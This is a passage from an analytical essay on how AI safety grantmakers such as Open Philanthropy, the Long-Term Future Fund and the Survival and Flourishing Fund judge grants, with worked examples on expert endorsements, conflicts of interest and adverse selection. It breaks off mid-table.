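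Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, and thought there was a case for any annual amount from zero to that figure. Many of its reasons for giving something did not depend on the papers. MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI systems the right values since 2001, when hardly anyone else was. It had also helped other useful projects get started, brought new people into the field, and put a lot of staff time into the review. Open Philanthropy also doubted its own verdict, since few people were clearly qualified to judge the work. Christiano, who had thought about related questions for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic.

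Christiano's opinion is difficult to weigh because his optimism may have come from understanding the problem better, as the funder suggested, and may also have come from having worked with MIRI. In a small field, the people who know most about a research programme are often the ones closest to it, so a funder that wants both expertise and independence may have to trade some of one for the other.

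Outsiders can check part of the evidence in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which covers the papers that were already public. Three of the four internal advisers allowed the funder to print their reviews. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) and called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts had responded.

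MIRI had predicted that its work would probably not impress the reviewers unless they had much more time to discuss it with the researchers, whether or not the research had made real progress. Soares later recalled putting the chance that external reviewers would call one of the papers good at 8%, and the chance for another at 20%. If he was right, the reviews were weak evidence. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed 90% of the time when a group has made no real progress and 80% of the time when it has. An evaluator who starts at 50% confidence that MIRI has made progress should, after a bad review, lower that confidence to

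0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 47%.

A review on this scale would then have changed almost nothing. But any group whose work is simply weak can make the same prediction and be right.

Gregory Lewis, a critic who debated the grant with MIRI's staff on the Effective Altruism Forum, struggled to imagine a fairer hearing for the research, since both Dewey and Christiano had worked with MIRI before. Even Dewey remained unconvinced after 100 hours, and Lewis thought the more likely explanation was that the research was not very good. MIRI's choice of problems worried him less, because he thought the field should try a variety of approaches.

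Soares blamed poor communication, much of it his own. Halfway through the review, Dewey wrote down what he had understood so far, and Soares discovered that Dewey had taken many of his ideas to be quite different ones. He also thought the reviewers had been judging the papers by the wrong standard. The two papers they found least impressive contained fairly easy proofs, one of which had taken less than a week. Soares thought these papers were valuable because they showed that two natural approaches to logical uncertainty were hard to reconcile, which had led to logical induction. MIRI had also submitted a paper it considered more impressive by academic standards, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet other criteria for the review.

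A specialist reviewing theory can tell fairly quickly whether a proof is hard. It is harder to judge whether somebody has asked the right question, because that depends on where the question leads, which may take years to become clear. In *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, MIRI used its exchange with Open Philanthropy to explain how its approach differed from others in the field. MIRI and the funder's scientific advisers thus disagreed partly about what a good result would look like, and reading the same five results more carefully could not have settled that part of the disagreement.

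Open Philanthropy changed its mind about MIRI because of a single new review. In 2017 a machine-learning researcher wrote very positively about logical induction, which no outsider had reviewed the year before. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers and by the machine-learning field generally. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. It gave $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. By then it had also made more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

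On balance, the advisers were still sceptical, but the modest claim that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" had become more convincing. Under hits-based giving, such a chance can be enough to justify a grant. If success would be worth 100 times the grant's cost, a favourable review that raises the chance of success from 1% to 3% lifts the expected value from one times the cost to three times, even though failure remains the most likely outcome. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, an online discussion of Dewey's essay, contains another argument, that a controversial line of research is worth supporting if it rests on reasonable assumptions that no other group is exploring.

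One good review is also easier to get the longer a funder looks for it. Suppose each qualified researcher has a 15% chance of being very enthusiastic about work that is actually weak. If a funder consults eight of them, the chance that at least one is enthusiastic is

1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 73%.

The weight the 2017 review deserves depends on how many comparable people the funder had asked about logical induction, and the grant page does not give that number. In the funder's favour, the reviewer was judging a new result, and the funder had not simply kept collecting opinions about the old ones.

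Lewis had bet Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. After the 2017 grant he conceded, accepting that MIRI was doing better than he had thought, and the winnings went to MIRI. The bet tested the funder's opinion of the research, not whether the research was valuable.

The published reasoning became much shorter after that. Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, has a three-sentence page on a later grant to MIRI of $2,652,500 over two years. It gives the amount, the general purpose and the planned activities: alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships. According to the 2016 page, there would be an in-depth reassessment two years later, and MIRI would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case to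 keep its funding. The later page doesn't mention whether that reassessment took place or what it found. Over the three grants, the annual amount rose from $500,000 to $1.25 million and then to about $1.33 million, while the explanation shrank from several thousand words to about sixty.

### When does an expert's endorsement add information?

A small fund can't commission twelve reviewers for a grant of $30,000, which is what Turner received in 2019. He was teaching to pay for his doctorate and wanted to spend a term or more on research instead. His method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an AI agent for changing its ability to achieve goals other than the one it has. The hope is that an agent told to make as many paperclips as possible would stop after a few thousand, because turning the world into paperclips would destroy its ability to do anything else.

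Because Habryka doubted the research direction, he based his case on how Turner worked. Turner had read and publicly reviewed a long series of mathematics textbooks, asked for criticism early, and started on unsolved problems before he had finished preparing. He soon made new contributions and began collaborating with DeepMind's safety team. Habryka wanted many more people to follow this example, and he asked readers of the Long-Term Future Fund's write-up not to take the grant as an endorsement of impact measures. He wrote much more about Turner's methods than about the proposed research, and many write-ups of grants to individuals have a similar balance.

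Good working habits were not quite enough for Habryka, who feared that funding impact measures could draw attention away from better approaches and spread philosophical assumptions he found dubious. He had not spent enough time on the field to put much weight on his own view, so he deferred to the researchers who were excited by Turner's work. He did not publish how many of the people he consulted supported or opposed it, or what any of them had read.

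Those details matter, as an invented example shows. An evaluator gives a research direction a 20% chance of being valuable. Each expert endorses a valuable direction 70% of the time and a worthless one 30% of the time, so one endorsement multiplies the odds by 7/3. The table shows how confident the evaluator is that the direction is valuable after hearing from the experts.

| What the evaluator hears | Chance that the direction is valuable |
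|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Three endorsements, each from someone who studied the work separately | 76% |
| Three endorsements from people repeating one colleague's opinion | 37% |
| Three separate endorsements and four separate rejections | 10% |

An evaluator who mentions only the three endorsements could be in any of the last three situations. Habryka reported the sceptics as well as the enthusiasts, which is more than most rationales do. Simply counting opinions may also mislead a funder who is looking for rare successes. Work that sharply divides seven experts, with some of them very excited, may be more likely to be exceptional than work that all seven find mildly promising. That would be a good reason to fund Turner despite the doubts, although Habryka did not give it.

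An endorsement is also stronger evidence if the expert is known to withhold it. The economist Tyler Cowen had vouched for one applicant in the 2019 round. Habryka trusted Cowen's judgement but gave the referral less weight because he didn't know how readily Cowen gave referrals. In the example above, an expert who endorsed worthless directions as often as worthwhile ones, 70% of the time, would provide no information.

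MIRI's $50,000 grant in the same round is a better test of whether several endorsements are stronger evidence than one, because Habryka named the endorsers. He counted in MIRI's favour the support of people he trusted, including Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn. It is doubtful that these were four separate judgements. Elsewhere in the Long-Term Future Fund's report, Habryka mentioned that Andrew Critch had worked at MIRI before founding BERI. Open Philanthropy had more than doubled its annual support after one enthusiastic review of logical induction, although its advisers remained sceptical on balance. Habryka's own evidence that MIRI was making progress was also logical induction, so adding his opinion to Open Philanthropy's partly counts the same result twice.

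The list also leaves out what each supporter believed. In 2016 Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly for its past contributions and the time its staff had spent on the review, though it doubted the research. A later funder who sees only the grant could easily mistake it for approval of the research.

Doubts can spread in the same way. A few days before the end of MIRI's 2016 fundraiser, Soares reported that it had raised about $384,000, perhaps 35 to 60% of what he would have expected from earlier years. Lewis suspected that Open Philanthropy's critical report had discouraged donors. Soares said donors might have expected Open Philanthropy to take over MIRI's funding. On either explanation, many smaller donors had reacted to one funder's judgement, so their withdrawal was hardly independent evidence against MIRI.

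Funders sometimes defer to others to avoid repeating work. Habryka recommended $27,000 for Jacob L., who was building a forecasting platform for researchers, without assessing the project in detail. BERI and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had already investigated it, and Jacob had come to the fund only because of logistical trouble with other grantmakers. This is reasonable if everyone remembers that there was only one investigation. Deference was a problem with David Girardo's $30,000 grant because a MIRI researcher recommended him and MIRI researchers were also going to assess the quality of his work. If they shared a mistaken view of which mathematics matters, their assessment would probably not reveal it.

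### How often do funders calculate?

Hardly any of these rationales contain an estimate of what the grant is worth. In 2023, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund guessed, in reply to a reader, that 5 to 20% of its grants got an explicit back-of-the-envelope calculation. Each evaluator chose whether to do one. The manager added that people often evaluate a series of similar grants and don't need to repeat the calculation every time. Another grantmaker had made estimates for whole classes of grants, such as independent researchers or websites, and mostly used rules of thumb for individual cases.

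A third grantmaker preferred to compare each proposal directly with a "breakeven" grant, one that only just deserves funding. If a proposal cost three times as much as the breakeven grant, the grantmaker asked whether it would do more good than three breakeven grants. Adam Gleave made a similar comparison in 2021, when he estimated the price of an extra hour of a student's research and compared it with what he would pay for an hour of a typical junior researcher's time.

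Comparison has a mathematical advantage when two grants are alike. Suppose an evaluator estimates the value of a grant by multiplying four guessed quantities, and each guess could easily be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of about

3^√4 = 9

in either direction. Now suppose the evaluator compares two grants for researchers' salaries, and three of the four quantities are the same for both, such as the value of a good result in that field. Those three cancel, along with their errors, and only the difference between the two researchers is left to guess. Nothing cancels like this when one grant pays for a mathematician and the other for a policy campaign.

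Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI safety, seems to find calculation most useful for comparing very different opportunities (*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, 2026). He puts numbers on things whenever he can and gives them real weight in his decisions. This helps his team compare, for instance, improving the American government's handling of AI safety with getting more technical research done. As far as he knows, nobody outside the team works this way, and he thinks most people are right not to. He writes that their calculations are often terrible and "much worse than mere intuition", even when they are mathematically minded. He recommends that they instead keep a list of opportunities of roughly equal value, work out how these compare with the funding bar, and judge new proposals against them.

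Stein-Perlman attributes his team's success to being good at quantifying the value of very different goals, and to being small enough to share information and resolve disagreements. Readers have to take this largely on trust. He warns that many of his observations do not come from experience and that he lacks good feedback loops, so he can't easily tell whether the team picks better grants by using numbers than it would have by intuition.

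His advice also suggests that precision near the funding bar isn't worth much. Suppose a dollar at the bar buys one unit of value. A grantmaker who moves $1 million from a project at the bar to one worth ten times as much per dollar gains 9 million units. One who correctly approves a $1 million project worth 1.5 units per dollar gains only half a million. A rough estimate should identify the tenfold opportunity if its errors are smaller than tenfold, but an estimate built from four guesses of the quality described above may be off by tenfold or more.

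Written calculations have another benefit, which doesn't depend on their accuracy. In 2019 Habryka used one to explain why the Long-Term Future Fund made no grants below $10,000. He assumed that processing the grants took one and a half employees. Each could have earned $150,000 elsewhere and cost the movement another $18,000 in tax on a $60,000 salary:

(150,000 + 18,000) × 1.5 = $252,000 a year.

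With just under 100 grants a year, this came to between $2,000 and $3,000 per grant, after Habryka corrected an arithmetic mistake that readers had found in his first version. One reader also objected to counting the full salary each employee had given up. Counting only the tenth of it that the employee might have donated, plus the salary the charity actually pays, lowers the total to $112,500, or a little over $1,100 per grant. Another reader pointed out that even a $2,000 overhead could not justify the minimum, since a very good $5,000 grant might be worth $50,000. Because Habryka had written down his numbers, readers could find and dispute the assumption that more than doubled the cost.

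## How much depends on the person rather than the project?

Habryka supported Turner's way of working more than his theory, and many other rationales also rest on a judgement of the applicant. Some of the evidence for these judgements is easier for outsiders to check than the rest. Anyone can read an applicant's earlier research and can usually examine the results of a finished project. A recommendation means little to outsiders unless the write-up names who gave it. Nobody outside the fund can check what an evaluator learned from talking with an applicant, yet in some write-ups this is a main reason for the grant.

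### Three researchers and a near stranger

In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 round, Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo. All three were doing "deconfusion" research, which tries to make vague ideas about AI clear enough to reason about precisely. Kunapuli wanted to learn from biology how an AI system could explore safely. He noted in his application that most mutations destroy neither the organism nor its ecosystem, even though both are very complex. Srinivasan hoped to prove what a given AI system can and can't represent. For example, AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, can represent only board positions, so it can't plan a takeover. He wanted to make such claims rigorous for future systems. Girardo was looking for the basic elements of layered abstractions.

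Zhu justified each grant by citing its promising research direction and how much he learned from talking with the applicant. He knew Srinivasan especially well because they had founded a software company together, which he mentioned in the write-up.

In the same round, Habryka recommended $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to study current AI techniques and AI safety before starting a doctorate. He did not know Lummis well and was less confident about this grant than about any other he recommended. He wrote that with slightly more time, he would probably have talked with Lummis in person. But the grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do much harm, so he was comfortable checking less.

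| Applicant | Earlier research cited | Projects cited | Recommendation cited | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunapuli | A summer at a complex systems institute | Six months helping to run an AI hardware startup | None | Zhu learned a lot each time |
| Srinivasan | Work at MIT on image classification and on finding structure in data | Two years managing six engineers | None | Zhu learned a lot each time |
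| Girardo | Experience in mathematics and theoretical neuroscience, but no results | None | Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher at MIRI | Zhu learned a lot each time |
| Lummis | None | An AI safety event that the fund had paid for | Generally positive reviews, which Habryka had not examined closely | Few |

On paper, Lummis's record is not clearly weaker than the others'. The main difference is in the last column. Lummis received a third as much money, but may have asked for less, and a funder loses less if a period of study goes badly than if a research programme does.

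If an evaluator learns a lot from someone, that person probably knows things the evaluator doesn't, but this is weaker evidence that they can carry out a research programme alone. An evaluator who knows less about a subject will also learn more from almost anyone who has studied it. Zhu's comment might have been more informative if he had described something he learned, or compared the three applicants with people he had enjoyed talking to but would not have funded.

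Sometimes the person mattered much more than the project. John Salvatier, who was studying how experts pass on their skills, asked the fund for money to hire Connor Flexman. After talking with Flexman, Habryka recommended paying him $20,000 directly, so that Flexman could move to other research if the collaboration didn't suit him. Habryka also liked the forecasting website Metaculus, which asked for $150,000, but he recommended only $70,000 because nobody worked on it full-time. He could imagine strongly recommending the full amount if a competent person took charge.

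### Why most serious applications fail

Doubts about people also explain most refusals of projects within a fund's scope, according to *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022). Linch (Linchuan Zhang) wrote it after about four months as a part-time grantmaker, first at the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund may reject more than half of its applications straight away because they have no plausible way to improve the long-term future. When it refuses a project it has considered seriously, it is usually because the applicants seem to lack general competence or the particular skills the project needs. Linch adds that the fund may instead have vetted a good applicant badly, and that it can't tell the two cases apart.

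After these refusals, outsiders often tell each other that the fund won't support a certain research area or region, when usually it just hasn't found a suitable applicant there yet. Linch therefore advises people to apply even if others in their area have been turned down. The process also isn't designed to discover that someone who submits a poor research plan might make an excellent founder or operations manager.

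The essay contains no counts, so "most" is one manager's impression, but it is consistent with the earlier tally, in which nearly every write-up mentioned the applicant's track record.

### First grants and renewals

Newcomers have little or no record, so evaluators have to find other evidence. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford. Zhang and colleagues report that its managers compared him with graduates of the MATS training programme who would only just deserve funding. They thought he was more self-motivated than the median graduate and better at finding research directions without help. Some doubted the directions he had proposed, but they did not consider this critical because the grant was meant to build his skills and career.

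Joshua Clymer had worked on recruiting people to AI safety and on communication, but never on a technical project. He asked for $1,500 for computing time to test whether language models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks will also follow them on hard ones. The fund liked the experiment because it was cheap and feasible and addressed an obvious difficulty in alignment. Zhang and colleagues say much more about the experiment than about Clymer, which makes sense when a grant pays for one well-defined test rather than a year of someone's time.

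An evaluator can also get to know a stranger quickly. In 2021 the fund considered paying seven months of a doctoral student's costs at Oxford. The evaluator did not know the student, so he was interviewed on a call about his motives and plans. His thoughtful answers suggested that he would work on the problems the fund cares about. Any applicant can be given an hour-long call like this, but few have had years of conversation with a fund manager.

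For a renewal, evaluators usually want to see what the last grant produced, and they can refuse if the results are weak. Sometimes the fund builds this check into the first grant. In 2021 it shared the cost of a $106,000 grant to Josh Jacobson, who planned to research practical ways to protect people's lives and make them more productive. He would get half the money at once and the rest only after a satisfactory progress report at six months.

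A strong record can also help a grantee win more funding after an unproductive period. Robert Miles had published no new videos for about a year when the fund gave him another $121,575. Zhang and colleagues counted this against him, but thought his earlier videos had made a surprisingly large impact, and he was asking for much less than he could earn elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires returning applicants to submit a new application, and its recommenders change every round, so they may never have dealt with the applicant before.

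### Does acquaintance favour insiders?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, argues that the fund favours insiders because it relies on personal acquaintance. This could happen at admission, because recommenders are only sure to consider an application if it has received a Speculation Grant, an early payment that a trusted individual called a Speculator can approve. According to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, there were about 40 Speculators in early 2025, 18 of whom had agreed to be named. The named Speculators included Mowshowitz, Habryka, Soares and Benson-Tilsen, who had recommended Girardo six years earlier.

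The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Applications without one rarely reach evaluation, so the figure seems mainly to reflect that filter rather than a high acceptance rate. Independent researchers must also find a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive the money for them, before they apply. Getting a Speculation Grant and finding a sponsor will both be easier for someone with friends in the field.

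The Long-Term Future Fund's circle is also small. In 2021 it paid a quarter of the budget that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had requested for a new team that included Linchuan Zhang. The evaluator cited Zhang's forecasting record, some of his forum comments and an impression that several researchers thought he was smart, but had not looked at any of his written work. By the following January, Zhang was evaluating applications for the same fund. This could show that informal reputation identifies capable people early, or that a closed circle was confirming its own judgement.

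The usual defence is that private knowledge is evidence, especially in a young field where formal credentials are not very informative. Srinivasan had dropped out of MIT, so a fund that relied on degrees might have overlooked him. Zhu had spent two years seeing how he handled responsibility, which Zhu couldn't have learned from a CV. Zhu learned less in that time about whether Srinivasan could develop a new mathematical framework, and a former business partner may find it hard to be objective. Open Philanthropy made the general argument in an essay on hits-based giving. It hired specialists with strong connections in their fields, knowing that some would be friends with potential grantees. It accepted a "greatly elevated risk" of losing objectivity because avoiding such ties too strictly would mean missing some of the best grants.

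Acquaintances can have a large advantage even if the evaluator is perfectly fair. Suppose applicants' ability follows a bell curve, and only those at least one standard deviation above average, about 16% of them, deserve a grant. The evaluator's impressions are far more reliable for acquaintances. Real differences in ability account for 80% of the variation in those impressions, but for only 20% with strangers, where the rest is noise. A sensible evaluator discounts noisy impressions, so an applicant has to make an impression that is

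1/√0.8 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations above average for an acquaintance, and

1/√0.2 ≈ 2.2 for a stranger.

About 13% of acquaintances and 1.3% of strangers pass, although the two groups are equally able. So the objection and the defence are both right. The evaluator uses good evidence honestly, and outsiders are still ten times less likely to pass. Ignoring what the evaluator knows about acquaintances would make the system more equal only by rejecting good applicants. Learning more about strangers would work better. If a call or a small trial project raised the reliability of the evaluator's impressions of them from 20% to 50%, about 8% would pass.

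### What the conflict-of-interest rules cover

Evaluators also have loyalties, and conflict-of-interest rules are meant to limit their influence. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund had no precise definition of a conflict. A manager described the procedure in reply to a forum question, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*. Someone noted the possible conflict in a shared spreadsheet, and the other managers decided whether their colleague should withdraw from the vote, though until then they had always agreed with the colleague's own view. Any manager could also veto a grant.

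The following year, Habryka's *Request for Feedback* (2020) presented draft rules that required managers to recuse themselves, or step aside from a decision, only for a few very close relationships. Some readers found this too lax. Habryka replied that often only one or two managers knew enough to assess a project, and they were also the most likely to have a conflict of interest. Jonas Vollmer objected that a recused manager could still pass on information about the applicant. In Habryka's experience, people who stepped aside also stopped arguing for the grant, and their part-time colleagues didn't have time to learn what they knew. He preferred to disclose conflicts, examine those grants more carefully and veto any that seemed to result from favouritism.

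EA Funds, which runs the fund, later moved closer to Vollmer's position. According to *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, the EA Funds website repeatedly mentioned a conflict policy without linking to one, and a beta version of the policy appeared in a forum comment in January 2022. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is a public summary of internal rules. The table compares these three sets of rules and applies them to a case like Zhu's, in which an old business partner asks for money.

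| Rules | When evaluators step aside | An old business partner applies | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund draft, 2020 | For close family, and for romantic partners until a year after the relationship ends | The evaluator discloses the tie but can vote | Many of the ties that don't require recusal, such as sharing a home |
| EA Funds beta version, 2022 | By default, for any tie that could seriously bias them, including close friendship | The evaluator steps aside if the tie is still close enough to cause bias | Nothing, unless managers choose to disclose it |
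| Coefficient Giving, current | When the legal team recommends it | The evaluator reports the tie and the legal team recommends a remedy | No stated rule for individual grants |

The 2020 draft would have let most evaluators vote but required the fund to tell donors about their ties. The 2022 version keeps more of them out of the vote but doesn't require any disclosure to donors. Larks, a reader of the draft, had argued that disclosure matters more for a fund that depends on the public. Open Philanthropy's few main donors could ask about a conflict privately, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund's donors could judge only what it published. The fund has still published some recusals. According to its 2021 report, for example, Evan Hubinger took no part in the vote on Adam Shimi, a collaborator of his.

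The 2022 version also makes an exception when recusal would leave nobody able to evaluate a grant. If the fund can't pass the application to another good grantmaker, it prefers a conflicted evaluation to none. One example is an AI safety researcher who shares a house with the only person who understands the research area. The exception is sensible, but it applies mostly in small, specialised fields, where conflicts are most common.

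Coefficient Giving's grant investigators must list close friends, relatives, former employers, mentors and other relevant ties at least once a year. Depending on how serious a conflict is, the legal team may recommend disclosure to the other approvers, an independent reviewer or recusal. Coefficient Giving also considers whether another suitable reviewer is available. Because a typical grant has only one other approver, the mildest remedy may mean telling a single colleague.

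Individual grantmakers also set their own limits. Linch at first stepped aside for even small conflicts of interest, but later would always do so for romantic relationships, very probably for employers and housemates, and probably for close friends. Linch also tries not to become too friendly with grantees, which prevents some conflicts.

After each round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund tops up each Speculator's budget according to how highly the recommenders value that person's grants. In the fund's example, a Speculator called Alice starts with $200,000 and gives away $50,000. The recommenders' valuation earns her $99,000, so she ends with $249,000. If Alice is also a recommender, the fund excludes her own valuations from this calculation. A Speculator who backs weak projects by friends will therefore lose influence, provided the recommenders aren't friends with the same people.

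## How do funders ask what would happen without their grant?

Eleven of the 23 write-ups in the earlier tally discuss what would happen without the grant. Evaluators may be asking whether the project would go ahead anyway, whether another funder would pay for it, or what else the fund could do with the money. Rationales often don't separate these questions, although the answers can differ. For example, if another funder would have paid, the project would have gone ahead without the grant, and the grant's effect is to free that funder's money for something else.

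### Which difference does the grant make?

In April 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund made its largest grant of the round, $150,000, to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking. Oliver Habryka doubted that CFAR would remain as useful as it had been, partly because its founding staff had left. But CFAR had skipped a fundraiser the previous autumn while it investigated its mistakes in handling a community dispute, and he thought there was a good chance it would have to lay off much of its staff without the grant. The grant mattered less for the workshops CFAR ran with MIRI for programmers, which Habryka expected MIRI to fund anyway as long as CFAR survived to provide instructors.

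Ought was in no such danger when it received $50,000 in the same round. It got almost all its money from two sources and wanted more funders, which Matt Wage gave as a reason for the grant. In the previous round, the fund had judged that hiring held Ought back more than money did, so Ought would probably have done much the same research without the $50,000. The grant was more like insurance against losing one of its two main funders, though such a small sum would protect Ought only if more money could follow.

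Habryka considered other funders when Vyacheslav Matyuhin asked for $50,000 for Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. He thought the request suited the EA Meta Fund, a sister fund, slightly better, but the Meta Fund had declined it, so the Long-Term Future Fund paid. Habryka did not publish the Meta Fund's reasons, so readers can't tell whether it had doubts about Kocherga or had other priorities.

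Habryka was more open about a $25,000 grant to AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on alignment projects together. Nicole Ross, who worked on another grants programme, had also considered supporting the camp. She and Habryka agreed that the Long-Term Future Fund should pay, and he published her concerns with his own. One was that a bad experience at the camp could put talented people off AI safety altogether.

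Occasionally a fund finds out what happens without its grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report recommends another $150,000 for CFAR and $10,000 for a researcher, Jake Coble. The fund paid neither and listed both among applicants who had found other money or changed projects.

The decision on MIRI's $50,000 grant depended on what else the money could do. Habryka thought MIRI was one of the most competent teams in the field, but its finances were already solid, so he expected an extra dollar to achieve less there. He also argued against his own decision. If a few organisations are vastly better than the rest because of their staff and choice of problem, they may remain better even as they grow. Suppose an extra dollar at the best organisation once bought 20 units of value and now buys 5. That is still more than the 3 units bought by a newcomer's first dollar. The argument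 works only if the evaluator can identify the best organisation, and Habryka was not sure that he could.

The fund later asked donors to think about their own gifts in the same way. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh made up grants resembling real applications and sorted them by how much money the fund would need before making them. With only $100,000 for six months, it might support a highly recommended computer scientist for a year ($55,000). With $10 million, it might also pay $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers didn't consider particularly important. A new donation pays for the next grant on this list, which is usually worse than the fund's average grant. Zhang and Parikh told donors to give elsewhere or save their money if they knew of a better use for it.

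Writers disagree about whether donors should save their money or give it now. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, advises poorly informed donors who expect to learn more to wait, because the best opportunities are so much better than mediocre ones. *We need unhobbled donors* recommends giving quickly, before a large influx of new money changes which projects are neglected. A donor who already knows of a good project that others have overlooked can follow both pieces of advice.

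### What does another funder's refusal mean?

A grant makes the most difference when nobody else would pay, but the projects nobody else would pay for are more likely to be bad. A simple example shows how strong this adverse selection can be. Half of all projects are good, and each evaluator judges a project correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. If you alone judge a project and like it, the odds that it is good are 7 to 3, or 70%. Each refusal by another funder multiplies those odds by 3/7. After three refusals they are

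(7/3) × (3/7)³ = 9/49,

which is a probability of about 16%.

| What you know, besides liking the project yourself | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| One funder declined it | 50% |
| Two funders declined it separately | 30% |
| Three funders declined it separately | 16% |
| Three funders declined it, all repeating one adviser's opinion | 50% |
| Three funders declined it, with an even chance that they were all repeating one opinion | 42% |
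| Three funders have not paid, but each had only an even chance of having considered it | 51% |

The problem remains even if you never hear about the refusals. Of 1,000 projects, you would like 500, and 350 of those would be good. If each of the other three funders pays for everything it likes, about 439 of your 500 will get money from at least one of them. Your decision matters only for the other 61, and only about nine of those are good. So most of the money that makes a difference would be wasted, even though 70% of the projects you like are good.

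The lower rows of the table are probably more realistic, because alignment funders share advisers, staff and money. Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund while working at Open Philanthropy, and her supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed the fund. Historically, about 40% of the fund's money had come from Open Philanthropy. In August 2023, EA Funds announced that Bergal would step down as chair to help make the fund more clearly independent. Until then, if both funders rejected an applicant, those decisions were not necessarily independent. Coefficient Giving now helps new funders evaluate opportunities and find partners to share the cost. This saves them a lot of work, but funders who rely on the same assessment will repeat its mistakes.

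Donors can be wrong about what would happen without their grant. In *Select examples of adverse selection*, Zhang reports that several donors had supported projects because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would fund them anyway, and thought they were only paying sooner. A fund manager checked and found that the fund had already rejected some of these projects and would probably have rejected others.

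Zhang lists four possible reasons a project is still unfunded when a new funder finds it. Other grantmakers may never have looked at it, or they may have rejected it for bad reasons, for good reasons, or for reasons that don't matter to the new funder. Stein-Perlman's solution is to ask the other grantmakers, though he admits that they sometimes can't share what they know or would need too long to explain it fully.

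A grant can still be worth making after three independent refusals. If a good project is worth ten times the funding bar and a bad one only wastes the money, lowering the chance of success from 70% to 16% reduces the grant's expected value from seven times the bar to about 1.6 times, which still passes. If a good project is worth only three times the bar, the same refusals reduce the expected value from 2.1 times the bar to about half the bar, so the grant fails. A Manifund representative who replied to Zhang preferred to treat this kind of funding as early-stage investment, in which missing one enormous success is worse than backing 99 failures. On that view, Manifund had little reason to put much effort into avoiding adverse selection.

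### How much time does a close decision deserve?

Adverse selection matters less to a grantmaker who finds projects before anyone else has judged them, and Stein-Perlman thinks most of the value comes from finding or creating such projects. He calculates that finding a $1 million project worth ten times the funding bar gains $9 million. A correct close decision on a $1 million project gains $500,000, whether it funds a project worth 1.5 times the bar or rejects one worth half the bar, so it would take 18 of these decisions to match the one find.

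The benefit of evaluating a close case is smaller still, because evaluators make mistakes. Suppose a $1 million project is equally likely to be worth 1.5 times the bar or half of it. An evaluator who is right 70% of the time gains, on average,

0.5 × 0.7 × $500,000 − 0.5 × 0.3 × $500,000 = $100,000.

Spending the same hours searching would be better if it had more than a 1 in 90 chance of finding a $1 million project worth ten times the bar.

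How much this matters depends on who evaluates the application. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, or more than $15,000 an hour over 2,000 working hours. Ozzie Gooen estimated that a typical $20,000 application would take ten hours to evaluate. On the assumptions above, that work would gain about $2,000 if the case was close. This is a poor return for someone who could direct $150,000 in the same time, but it's still worthwhile for a part-time fund manager whose time is worth $100 an hour.

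Stein-Perlman accepts that grantmakers who are short of time will sometimes have to fund a project after little investigation or lose the chance. He makes an exception for projects that could do serious harm. He warns against rewarding applicants who hold back a request until it is urgent. A search for bargains will also turn up bad projects that other people were right to ignore. He expects real bargains mainly in important areas where no capable grantmaker is paying attention.

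### Why do funders wait for one another?

Counterfactual impact is a confusing guide when several funders are interested in one project. Suppose a project needs $100,000, and two funders each give half. If neither would have paid more, both can claim the whole project as their counterfactual impact, but if either would have paid for everything, neither can claim any of it. Stein-Perlman notes in a footnote that, in general, the counterfactual contributions of everyone involved needn't add up to the total.

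A funder who cares only about its own counterfactual impact will want others to pay first. *Philanthropic coordination*, an Effective Altruism Forum page, describes two donors who agree on the best charity but not on the second best. Each gives to their own second choice, expecting the other to fund the best charity, which then gets nothing. To illustrate the temptation with invented numbers, suppose each donor has $100,000, which is also the amount the best charity needs. Both value funding the best charity at 10 units, their own second choice at 6 and the other donor's second choice at 2.

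| What the two donors do | Value, as each donor sees it |
|---|---|
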